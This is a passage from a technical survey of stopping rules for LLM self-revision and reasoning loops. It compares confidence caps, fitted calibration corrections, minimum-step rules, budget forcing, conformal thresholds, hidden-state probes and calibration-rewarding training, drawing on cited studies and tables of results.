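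The cap could also depend on the source of the evidence. The fact-checking agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) gives each verdict a confidence and one of five source labels, which range from direct checks, such as running code, to the model's own memory. A builder could set a lower confidence cap for verdicts from memory, but the researchers used the labels only to analyse the results afterwards. The agent also assigns the labels itself, so a cap based on them would still rely on a kind of self-report.

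SteerConf limits the reported confidence when a model's answers disagree. Zhou and colleagues ask each question with five prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident. They multiply the average confidence by the share of answers that match the most common one, then by a score for how stable the confidences are. If three of the five answers match, the result can't exceed 0.6, even if the model reports 100% every time. This limit uses new information about each question, but it requires five calls.

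*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the double counting that a constant cap leaves in place. Its forecasting system has a model judge how each piece of evidence bears on each possible outcome, one piece at a time. A fixed formula then combines these judgments with a starting probability. If several pieces come from the same source, such as web pages that quote one report, the system keeps only one. It can also have the model judge the same piece repeatedly. Disagreement between those judgments can reduce the piece's weight, but agreement can't increase it.

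LEAP did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a single forecast made from all the same evidence. Chen and colleagues tested the method as a whole, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these safeguards. Still, the rule about repeated replies would suit a reasoning loop, where a controller could easily count three readings of one draft as three pieces of evidence.

### Fitted corrections

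Instead of choosing a cap by guesswork, a builder can collect reports on questions with known answers and fit a correction to them. The usual methods work on log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), which are zero at a confidence of 0.5 and positive above it. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected log-odds = a × (reported log-odds) + b

Temperature scaling fits only a and sets b to zero. This makes it a poor choice for very overconfident models, because a report above 0.5 stays above 0.5 whatever the value of a. If a model always reports more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time, temperature scaling can't bring its ECE below 0.5 minus its accuracy.

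Shen found this limit in practice. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its lowest possible ECE with temperature scaling was 0.276. Temperature scaling reached 0.283, while Platt scaling reached 0.060. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on PopQA, temperature scaling left Llama's ECE at 0.302, almost exactly the limit for a model that is right 20% of the time. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also reports better results with Platt scaling, and temperature scaling sometimes made ECE worse by as much as 0.19.

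As long as a is positive, Platt scaling leaves the order of the answers unchanged. For Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), it lowered ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and left AUROC at 0.723. The correction gives the controller a better place for its threshold. A τ of 0.8 on corrected reports corresponds to a different value on the original scale, which the data determine.

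The threshold has to suit the corrected scale. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to an overconfident model's answers to medical questions, which compressed reports between 0.5 and 1.0 into a range from about 0.50 to 0.62. With that correction and Confluent's default threshold of 0.8, no report would stop the loop, just as with a cap below τ. But the reports would keep their order, so a lower threshold could still separate higher-confidence answers from lower-confidence ones.

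Isotonic regression is closer to a cap because it can merge different reports. It fits a series of steps that never go down, joining neighbouring values when answers with the higher value were not right more often in the data. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence values to 5.3, and sometimes to one. The data give some support for these merges, whereas a cap merges everything above k regardless of how often the answers were right.

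All of these corrections need data from the task they are applied to. For Qwen2.5-7B, temperature scaling left the reports on school science questions almost unchanged but had to divide the log-odds by about nine on TruthfulQA. Shen also chose thresholds to keep errors below 20% on the science questions. With the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, all five models he tested exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A constant cap shared across tasks would have the same problem and be less adjustable.

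Even the direction of the correction can differ. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that forecasts improved when Platt scaling pushed them towards 0 and 1, whereas a cap lowers high values. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a fixed multiplier from earlier work, which would turn 0.90 into 0.98, made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

A correction can also depend on the situation. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate offset to Platt scaling for each of nine sources of questions. A loop could similarly use a separate offset for each iteration. In the earlier example of lucky high reports, a first report of 0.9 meant much less at iteration five than at iteration one. Offsets fitted to past runs could account for that difference, whereas a constant cap would give both answers the same value.

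### When high confidence is deserved

Some high reports are accurate, and lowering them can cause unnecessary rounds of revision. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, answered 99 of Sánchez's 102 chart questions correctly. If all of its first reports would have passed Confluent's default threshold, a cap of 0.75 would increase the number of model calls from about 204 to at least 2,040. Each answer would go through nine more rounds of revision, which could correct at most three of them because the other 99 were already right.

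A cap can also cause large errors when the controller combines reports. Ten independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true have about a 90% chance of all being true. If a cap lowers each reported confidence to 0.9, the product is about 0.35, and the loop would keep working on an answer that is probably right.

An upper limit on its own also gives evidence against an answer more weight than evidence for it. Suppose an answer starts at even odds, and two independent reports put its chance of being right at 0.99 and 0.05. If both numbers are accurate, the combined probability is 84%. Capping only the first report at 0.9 lowers the result to 32%. Adding a floor of 0.1 makes the limits symmetric and raises the result to 50%, which is still well below 84%.

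## Requiring a minimum number of steps

Under a minimum-step rule, a loop stops at the first iteration t where t ≥ m and c_t ≥ τ, or at the limit T if no iteration meets both conditions. The rule changes only loops that would have stopped before iteration m, which now run at least that far.

When reported confidence is always above τ, every loop stops at iteration m and the threshold has no effect. In EvoResearcher, every first report passed every threshold tested. If the second reports had also passed, a minimum of two iterations would have given every question exactly one review. Easy questions would have received as many iterations as hard ones, which confidence thresholds were supposed to prevent.

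The "warmup" setting in Shrivastava's code is the closest of the settings described earlier to a minimum number of steps. A builder who controls the loop's code can add a minimum with one line that checks the iteration count before checking the confidence.

### When another iteration helps

Suppose a share a of the current answers is right. Another iteration fixes a wrong answer with probability r and breaks a right one with probability b. Accuracy changes by:

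(1 − a)r − ab

The iteration helps on average only if:

r/b > a/(1 − a)

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives this condition and notes that the first formula holds exactly for any set of questions whose outcomes before and after are known. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, give the same condition for models that repeatedly revise their own answers.

The threshold that r/b must exceed rises steeply with accuracy. It is about 0.36 at 26.2%, EvoResearcher's starting score on MATH, and about 14.6 at 93.6%, its starting score on GSM8K. The loop raised both scores, so its revisions met both requirements. At 95% accuracy, an iteration that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

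In an older test, one round of self-correction lowered GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems from 191 to 183. Only 9 answers were wrong to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Reitich calculates that the round must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers, depending on how many of the 9 it fixed.

The table applies the formula to five tests of a single revision. The figures for the two Llama models come from Zhang's counts, given earlier. The rest come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), in which five models revised their answers without outside feedback. Its SAT task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH is a harder successor to Big-Bench Hard, and HLE is a set of expert-level exam questions.

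| Model and task | Accuracy before | r | b | r/b | r/b needed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | over 100 | 3.7 | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 20.0% |

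Revision was equally likely to correct a wrong answer in both Llama tests, but it was much less likely to make a right answer wrong on BoolQ than in the other test. It still lowered accuracy on BoolQ because nearly nine in ten answers were already right. On HLE, revision made most of DeepSeek's right answers wrong, but accuracy rose because DeepSeek had so few right answers before revision.

One minimum therefore can't suit both easy and hard questions. If a system received equal numbers of questions like those in the two Llama tests, a minimum of two steps would raise its average accuracy by about 12 points. A builder who looked only at the average would miss the slight drop in accuracy on the easy questions.

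Hard questions don't always benefit, though. In one of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each GSM8K problem and another model chose between them. Choosing raised accuracy on shorter problems but lowered it from 53.7% to 51.5% on problems with six or more sentences. This result is weak, because the drop amounts to only three problems and Reitich picked sentence count after trying six features. It does show that low accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a benefit, since r can also be low.

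Here, a is the accuracy of the answers the threshold would have accepted, because the other loops continue anyway. If reports are informative, accepted answers are more accurate than average and a minimum is harder to justify. In the earlier example with reports of 0.9 and 0.5, 70% of all answers were right, but 90% of those accepted at the first iteration were, which raises the required ratio from 2.3 to 9. If reports are saturated, the threshold accepts every answer, so a is the overall accuracy and a minimum can help most.

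### More iterations and their cost

If r and b stay the same from one iteration to the next, accuracy moves towards a fixed level:

r / (r + b)

Each iteration closes a fraction r + b of the remaining gap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a curve of this shape in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and report that it closely matches measured accuracy across various models and datasets. They estimate the whole curve from a single round of self-correction.

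At the same rates, repeated revisions would bring Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K to about 65%. The first revision added 25.6 points, a second would add about 12, and a third about 5. The 70B model's accuracy on BoolQ would approach 86.5%, which is below where it started, so further revisions would keep lowering it.

Assuming constant rates is probably optimistic, since answers that are still wrong after one revision tend to be harder to fix. Later iterations can also undo earlier repairs. *BiVerify* (2026) tracks a method that checks math answers by reasoning forwards and backwards. Of the 288 initially wrong answers that the method corrected at some point, 27 were wrong again at the end.

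Extra steps also require extra calls, and the gain per call varies widely. For Mistral Large on SAT, one extra call per question raised accuracy by about 30 points, or roughly 3 calls for each additional right answer. For Gemini 3 Pro on open-ended BBEH questions, a critique and a revision raised accuracy by 1.4 points, or about 140 calls for each additional right answer. Using that many calls may be justified in a medical system but is hard to justify in a chatbot.

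### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

A minimum can also apply inside a single chain of reasoning. It can prevent the controller from cutting the model off, or it can make the model continue when it would otherwise end its reasoning.

There is a good case for not stopping a model's reasoning too early. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that, on hard math problems, stopping based on confidence at a single step gave 44% accuracy, compared with 55% for full reasoning. A minimum number of steps could recover part of the difference by delaying some of those exits.

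The benefit of making a model continue is more doubtful. The best-known method is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. Whenever the model tried to end its reasoning too soon, the software removed the end marker and could add the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question and finds three.

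Budget forcing raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains flattened by the sixth added "Wait", and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

A smaller test in the same work is more informative about minimums. The researchers suppressed the end marker twice and varied what they put in its place:

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
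|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue without adding any text lowered two of the three scores. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that a prompt to reconsider helps more than longer reasoning alone.

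Later tests were less favorable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. It attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such experiments to length limits, which make the shorter runs less accurate by forcing the model to answer too soon.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three small reasoning models to make them continue. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% with 385 tokens of reasoning to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with nearly 16,000. They call the decline overthinking, and found the same rise and fall when they set a minimum number of reasoning tokens. They produced some of the shorter chains by cutting the reasoning off, so forcing the models to reason for longer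 may not explain all of the early rise.

They also sampled several answers after each "Wait" and found that the answers varied more as the reasoning got longer. They argue that a little extra variety helps a model find the right answer, but a lot of it makes the right answer less likely. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, accuracy was up to 22% higher when the tokens were split among separate attempts and the answer was chosen by vote than when they were spent on one longer attempt.

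Muennighoff and colleagues wondered whether forcing would work better on models trained with reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Budget Internalization* by training Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. On AIME, the trained model was 35 points more accurate than the original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30 points less accurate when both had 64,000, because it rarely used the extra tokens.

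They then removed the trained model's final answer and added "Wait" to make it continue, up to four times. The table shows the difference from letting the same model stop by itself.

| Benchmark | Total limit of 4,000 tokens | Total limit of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | −36.1 points | 0.0 points |
| GPQA | −51.0 points | +2.7 points |
| LiveCodeBench | −5.1 points | +5.0 points |

The large losses presumably happened because the forced reasoning used up the space for an answer. A minimum set close to the loop's limit could have the same effect. With plenty of space the losses disappeared, but forcing the model to reason longer recovered little of what the original model gained from longer reasoning. The model had apparently learned a shorter way of reasoning, and making it write more did not reverse that.

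*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that budget forcing lowered accuracy in almost all cases for models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The extra tokens often overwrote useful partial work. Repetition is another risk. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if it contains the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. With no randomness in its output, one small model looped on 51% of its attempts at hard AIME problems and 13% at easy ones. It therefore looped more on the problems where a minimum should help most. The more a model repeats a passage, the more likely it is to repeat it again. Larger models looped less, and randomness mostly prevented looping.

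Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions and found little or no gain for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher settings with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 improved when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because 256 was too few for the model to finish.

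### Up to twelve rounds

Most of these experiments used small or older models. But in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Scoville, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of up to twelve rounds with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each round, the model assesses its progress, estimates what the problem still requires, plans the next action and carries it out. The loop ends when the model assesses the problem as solved.

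To see what each round contributed, the researchers cut the reasoning off after every round and asked for a final answer. Accuracy rose over the first rounds and then levelled off. GPT-5.4, which one of the study's figures labels GPT-5.5, gained the most. Extra rounds clearly helped on hard programming problems but made no significant difference on easy and medium ones, as the break-even formula would suggest.

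About 96% of Gemini's loops ended after one round, compared with about 71% of GPT-5.4's, and Claude's share was in between. Requiring at least two rounds would therefore add a second round of four model calls to nearly all of Gemini's questions.

Gemini's average accuracy over the six benchmarks was 84.2%, so most of its wrong answers must have come from loops that stopped after one round. The experiment can't show whether a second round would have corrected them, because those loops never ran one. The curves describe rounds that the model judged necessary, and forced rounds could be less useful.

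The loop's advantage over a single call is also hard to trust. GPT-5.4 solved 70% of the AIME problems with the loop but only 5% when called directly, which is implausibly low for a model of its generation. The comparison between rounds doesn't depend on the 5% figure.

A minimum number of steps would have to keep a model working past the point where it becomes wrongly confident, as one of Gemini's runs shows. Gemini had to find the fewest moves that swap two pieces on a network without a collision. In the first three rounds, it chose a standard algorithm and wrote a full solution, and its estimated uncertainty fell almost to zero. In the fourth, it tested the solution on unusual networks and found one where the algorithm failed. Its estimated uncertainty jumped to 0.8, and it eventually found a correct method.

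With a confidence threshold, the loop would probably have returned the wrong solution, and a minimum of three rounds would not have prevented it. A minimum of four would have worked here, but nobody could have known that number in advance. The test on unusual cases exposed the error, and a rule could have required that test in the first round.

### Delaying an uninformative report

A more serious objection to a minimum is that it delays the controller's use of the reported confidence without improving the report. In the earlier example of lucky high reports, the answer never changes. With a minimum of three and a limit of five, the controller can stop only on the third, fourth or fifth report. It accepts 79.4% of the answers, and 84.1% of those are right. A loop with no minimum and a limit of three gives the same figures and takes two fewer iterations.

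In practice, later confidence reports may be worse than earlier ones. If confidence rises with each pass whether or not the answer improves, as it did for Prasad and Nguyen's debaters, more wrong answers will have confidence above τ at iteration m than at iteration one. A controller that ignores all reports before iteration m may also discard its best evidence, since Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues found that early confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than late confidence.

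A minimum number of steps guarantees some work before the loop stops. In EvoResearcher, a minimum of two iterations would have restored the reviews skipped because of the threshold. This is an advantage over a cap, which can't add one iteration without adding all of them.

However, the value of a required step depends on the work the model does in it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models with an extra pass that contained only a message that the answer was wrong and a request for another. Accuracy rose by 2.45% on average, and some of that gain came from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where learning that one option is wrong narrows the choice.

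Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training*, noticed that when a model reads its previous reasoning and tries again, the new reasoning often closely resembles the old. Their method continues only when the model's sampled answers disagree, then uses a new prompt and a measure of word overlap to push the model towards a different approach. A builder who sets a minimum number of steps could use the same kind of prompt and measure so that the model tries a different approach when it is forced to continue.

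Liu and Meng found that the wording of the extra pass can affect whether it lowers accuracy. Of the seven models they tested on math and reasoning questions, only o3-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and o4-mini did not lose accuracy through self-correction. The other four, including GPT-5, did. When they told GPT-4o mini to verify its answer before changing it, the rate at which it broke right answers fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The instruction prevented nearly all the damage, but a larger gain would require a higher r.

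### Waiting for an event

A minimum can depend on what has happened in the loop instead of how many iterations have passed. *ConCISE* (Qiao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a method for shortening written reasoning, in effect waits until the model has produced a first answer. It inserts a phrase such as "So I'm" after each step and adds up the probabilities of next words that express certainty. The reasoning ends when the total exceeds 0.5.

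The total stays close to zero before the first answer and is still low at that answer. It rises sharply after the model has reconsidered once, and averages 0.93 by the last reconsideration. The earliest stop therefore comes later when the model needs more steps to reach an answer, which isn't possible with a fixed m.

The rule gives limited protection, because having an answer is no evidence that the answer is right. The rise in confidence after one reconsideration could also be the unsupported growth that the objection describes. And in a loop that drafts and revises, every iteration ends with an answer, so the first iteration already meets the requirement. Such a loop needs to require a different event, such as a completed review or a check by something other than the model.

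*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives a formula that shows what an outside check contributes. In the notation used here, it breaks the two rates into parts:

r = (chance the check catches a wrong answer) × (chance the model then repairs it)

b = (chance the check flags a right answer) × (chance the model then breaks it)

Suppose 30% of answers are wrong. The check catches 80% of them and the model repairs 70% of those, so r, the fraction of wrong answers repaired, is 0.56. The check also flags 5% of right answers and the model breaks 40% of those, so b, the fraction of right answers broken, is 0.02. The error rate falls from 30% to 14.6%.

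Now suppose the check flags an error without supplying the fact the model lacks, and the repair rate drops to 5%. Then r is 0.04, and the error rate ends at 30.2%. Catching errors doesn't lower the error rate if the model can't fix them, so the check should return information the model can use, such as the failed test case or the correct reference value.

A minimum step count forces the model to revise its answer, whereas a rule that requires a check lets the loop stop with the answer unchanged if it passes. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included material from another model, it broke 100. A controller that ran the tests first could have stopped on all 357. In the GPT-4 experiment, revising only the answers known to be wrong raised the score from 191 to 195, while revising without that knowledge lowered it to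 183. Real checks are less reliable than an answer key, so using them would usually produce a score between those two.

Access to the original evidence can have a similar effect. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested models that correct written transcripts of speech. In three collections, a model that revised its own transcripts without hearing the recording introduced errors into 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of those that had none. These percentages rest on few error-free transcripts and include changes that affected only spelling. For example, the model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", but left the phrase alone when it had the recording. Hearing the recording made the model more cautious in general, so it also repaired fewer of its own errors. When it corrected another system's transcripts, it did less damage and made more repairs.

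These results agree with a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, which concluded that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available. The survey found no earlier work in which a prompted model's own feedback was enough for general tasks. Stav and colleagues' gains on SAT qualify that conclusion, because the model can check a SAT answer in simple steps without outside feedback. Across BBEH subtasks, the average gain from revision also tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

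Many questions, such as whether a legal argument is sound, have no quick outside check. A loop that requires one before stopping would run to its limit every time, just as it would with a cap below τ. The builder has to choose a substitute for those cases, such as a review by a different model, and a minimum of one or two iterations may be the best option left.

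## Replacing or repairing the stopping signal

Neither a cap nor a minimum-step rule makes the model's reported confidence more informative. A builder can instead have the controller use another signal, such as changes between drafts, the model's hidden states or the result of a test. The builder can also set the threshold from measured errors, or train the model to report its confidence more accurately. Most of these options need more data or more access to the model than the two rules.

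### Drafts that stop changing

The cheapest replacement ignores confidence and measures whether the drafts are still changing. Shrivastava uses a small local model to turn each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The controller then computes the distance between successive drafts:

d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1})

Here e_t is the embedding of draft t. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. The loop stops when the distance is below 0.06 twice in a row. Requiring two in a row, known as a patience window, keeps one minor revision from ending the loop.

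On one question, whether cypress and Ajuga are both genera, the second draft was much longer than the first, and the distance between them was 0.144. The next two distances were 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft instead of running to its limit of six.

On 60 test questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than running six rounds, with no detectable change in quality. But the fixed limit of three rounds saved 53% at similar quality, so the simpler rule was better here. This is likely partly because 80% of the distances were below 0.06. When most revisions pass the threshold, the patience window largely determines when the loop stops. The window needs two distances, so it also acts as a minimum-step rule with m = 3.

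Picking the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised quality by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than any stopping rule did. Noise probably accounts for some of that gain, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high even when the drafts are equally good.

The main weakness of the method is that a stable answer can be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that answers can be stable both on questions the model has solved and on questions it can't solve. An embedding may also change very little after a small but decisive edit, such as a different digit in a long answer.

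### Thresholds set on labelled examples

Wang and colleagues' own method, Conformal Thinking, keeps the confidence threshold but chooses it from data. The builder sets an acceptable error rate ε and supplies questions with known answers. For each possible threshold τ, the method works out where the model would have stopped on every question and calculates:

risk(τ) = (questions where τ causes a stop on a wrong answer) / (all questions)

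It then adds an allowance for the limited sample and keeps the thresholds whose total is at most ε. From those, it chooses the one that wastes the least reasoning.

The allowance can be large with few labelled questions. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version, √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of labelled questions and δ is the acceptable chance that the true risk exceeds ε. With 50 questions and δ = 0.1, the allowance is about 15 percentage points, so a builder who wants a risk of at most 20% needs a threshold with a measured risk of about 5% or less. With 1,000 questions, the allowance is about 3 points.

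Wang and colleagues tested their method on 40 random splits of competition math problems, with 50 labelled questions in each. The risk on new questions often exceeded the target without an allowance but consistently stayed below it with one.

This method improves on correcting individual reports because it measures the errors of the whole stopping rule, including those from lucky high reports. In the earlier example, every report of 0.9 was calibrated on its own, but 17.9% of all loops stopped at a report of 0.9 with a wrong answer. A target of 10% would have ruled out that threshold.

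The guarantee limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all questions, not of accepted answers. If a threshold stops only 20% of the loops, a 10% limit therefore allows half of the accepted answers to be wrong.

The method also can't create information that the signal lacks. If a model always reports 95% and is right 80% of the time, every threshold that stops the loop has a 20% risk. With a target of 10%, the method would reject them all, and the builder would still need another signal. Wang and colleagues tested measures based on token probabilities, a probe and the number of tokens used, but not self-reports.

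### Giving up on unsolvable questions

An upper threshold saves little on a question the model will never solve, because confidence may stay low until the budget runs out. Wang and colleagues therefore add a lower threshold, which rises as the model uses more tokens. If confidence falls below it, the model gives up. The threshold is:

lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−a(w − sB)))

Here w is the number of tokens used and B is the budget. The threshold rises from about l to about u. The parameter a sets how steeply it rises, and s sets when it rises. For example, with l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and aB = 10, the model needs a confidence of 0.07 after a quarter of the budget, 0.45 after half and 0.83 after three quarters.

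The labelled questions determine the shape of this curve, so that the model seldom gives up on questions it would have answered correctly. Wang and colleagues found that the lower threshold added little when three-quarters of the questions were solvable, but saved many tokens at similar accuracy when at least half were unsolvable. The threshold would never stop a model with saturated self-reports, because they stay above it throughout.

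Both thresholds depend on new questions resembling the labelled ones. The lower threshold became less reliable when the labelled questions needed shorter reasoning than the new ones. Thresholds chosen on math problems still met their targets on science questions, and vice versa. But Shen's thresholds, chosen on science questions, exceeded their error limit on TruthfulQA, so a builder can't count on thresholds working on a different kind of question.

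A builder who has token probabilities but no answer key could use the running total of evidence that Xu and colleagues developed. The method needs about 100 sample chains to learn the difference between settled and unsettled reasoning. Across three models and three benchmarks, it saved about 10% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points. DEER, which uses a single threshold, saved slightly fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

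### Classifiers on hidden states

Conformal Thinking can also select between signals. When the options for Qwen3-8B included a probe trained on similar math problems, the method consistently selected the probe.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes for two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Each probe takes a weighted combination of the hidden states from all the reasoning so far and gives a probability for each of four answer options. It is trained to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. This is a sensible target for a stopping rule, because further reasoning can't correct an error if the model is going to keep the same answer.

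On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. At that rate, a model with 90% accuracy would lose 2.7 points. Much of the reasoning on MMLU made no difference to the answer. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe assigned at least 90% confidence to the final answer at every step.

On GPQA, which has harder questions, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of performance but saved only 50% of the tokens. The two results are hard to compare because this threshold is lower, and a builder would have to choose it before knowing how well it worked. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

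One example shows how a probe can cause a premature stop. The question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, the model accounted for the difference between the versions and changed its answer. A stopping threshold of 80% would have ended the reasoning before that step.

These probes need a fixed list of options. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that also works for open-ended answers. It is a single extra layer that starts as a copy of the model's last layer and predicts at every token whether the model's eventual answer has already appeared in the reasoning. The reasoning ends when more than half of the last ten predictions are positive. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

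| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, TERMINATOR | Average reasoning saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1% | 90.7% | 55% |
| HumanEval | 94.9% | 95.7% | 30% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 69.4% | 29% |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 55.7% | 14% |

The predicted probability jumped sharply when the answer appeared on MATH-500 and HumanEval, but the change was less distinct on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The classifier usually stopped late on GPQA, which limited the savings. On AIME, it tended to stop early if the answer appeared in the last fifth of the reasoning, which happened in 34% of the chains. These early stops may explain much of the five-point loss.

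The classifier's training data came from about 110,000 chains. Another model searched each chain for the point where the final answer first appeared, and found a usable point in 75% of them. The chains it could not label were typically almost twice as long as the rest, so the training data contained too few long chains. Generating and labelling the chains took about 1,400 GPU-hours.

The classifier adds little overhead when it runs. On a sample of MATH-500 problems, the average response time fell from 33 seconds to 14. Nagle and colleagues estimate that saving 30% of the tokens on each of about 200,000 prompts with long reasoning would offset the resources used for the training data. But each model needs its own classifier, which may save less on unfamiliar questions. A version trained only on programming tasks saved just 4% on GPQA.

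Both studies stopped single chains of reasoning. A loop of separate drafts and reviews would need a classifier that predicts whether later iterations will change the answer, and neither study tested one.

### A reward for accurate confidence

If the builder can train the model, another option is to repair the self-report. Ordinary training for correctness ignores the confidence c that the model states. A squared-error reward, based on the Brier score, includes it:

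reward = v − (c − v)²

Here v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [−c²] = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The term (c − p)² is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model reports the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.60 gives an average reward of 0.36, and reporting 0.95 gives 0.24. The highest possible average reward, p², increases with p, so finding better answers still raises the reward.

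This reward favors discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. Reporting 0.9 and 0.5 gives an average reward of (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.53, while reporting 0.7 every time gives 0.49. However, the incentive to correct small errors is weak. Reporting 0.95 when the true probability is 0.90 lowers the average reward by only 0.0025, so training may leave small errors near the top of the scale, where builders often set τ.

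*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives the same reward from confidence thresholds. A user accepts an answer only if the model's reported confidence c is at least t. The model earns 1 for an accepted right answer, −1 for an accepted wrong one and 2t − 1 for a rejected answer. Averaged over t from 0 to 1, this reward is 2vc − c², where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This equals the squared-error reward, which therefore trains the model to report confidence that can be used with any threshold the builder might choose.

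The researchers first tried putting the threshold in the prompt and rewarding the model for deciding correctly whether to answer, but its refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. Rewarding the confidence report worked much better. On 100 very hard math problems, Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training. Its smoothed calibration error was 0.18 instead of 0.56, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

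The researchers trained the model on math alone, and the improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On SimpleQA's factual questions, training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46. It answered only 6% of those questions correctly, so its confidence was still far too high.

### Training confidence in individual claims

The same paper extends the method to intermediate claims, without requiring labels for which claims are true. The model divides its solution into claims and gives each a confidence. Training combines these confidences into one number and compares it with the correctness of the final answer. The researchers tried using both the product of the confidences and the lowest one.

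| Qwen3-4B on hard math problems | AUROC, whole answers | Calibration error, whole answers | AUROC, single claims | Calibration error, single claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Trained with the product | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Trained with the minimum | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

(GPT-5 judged whether the individual claims were correct.)

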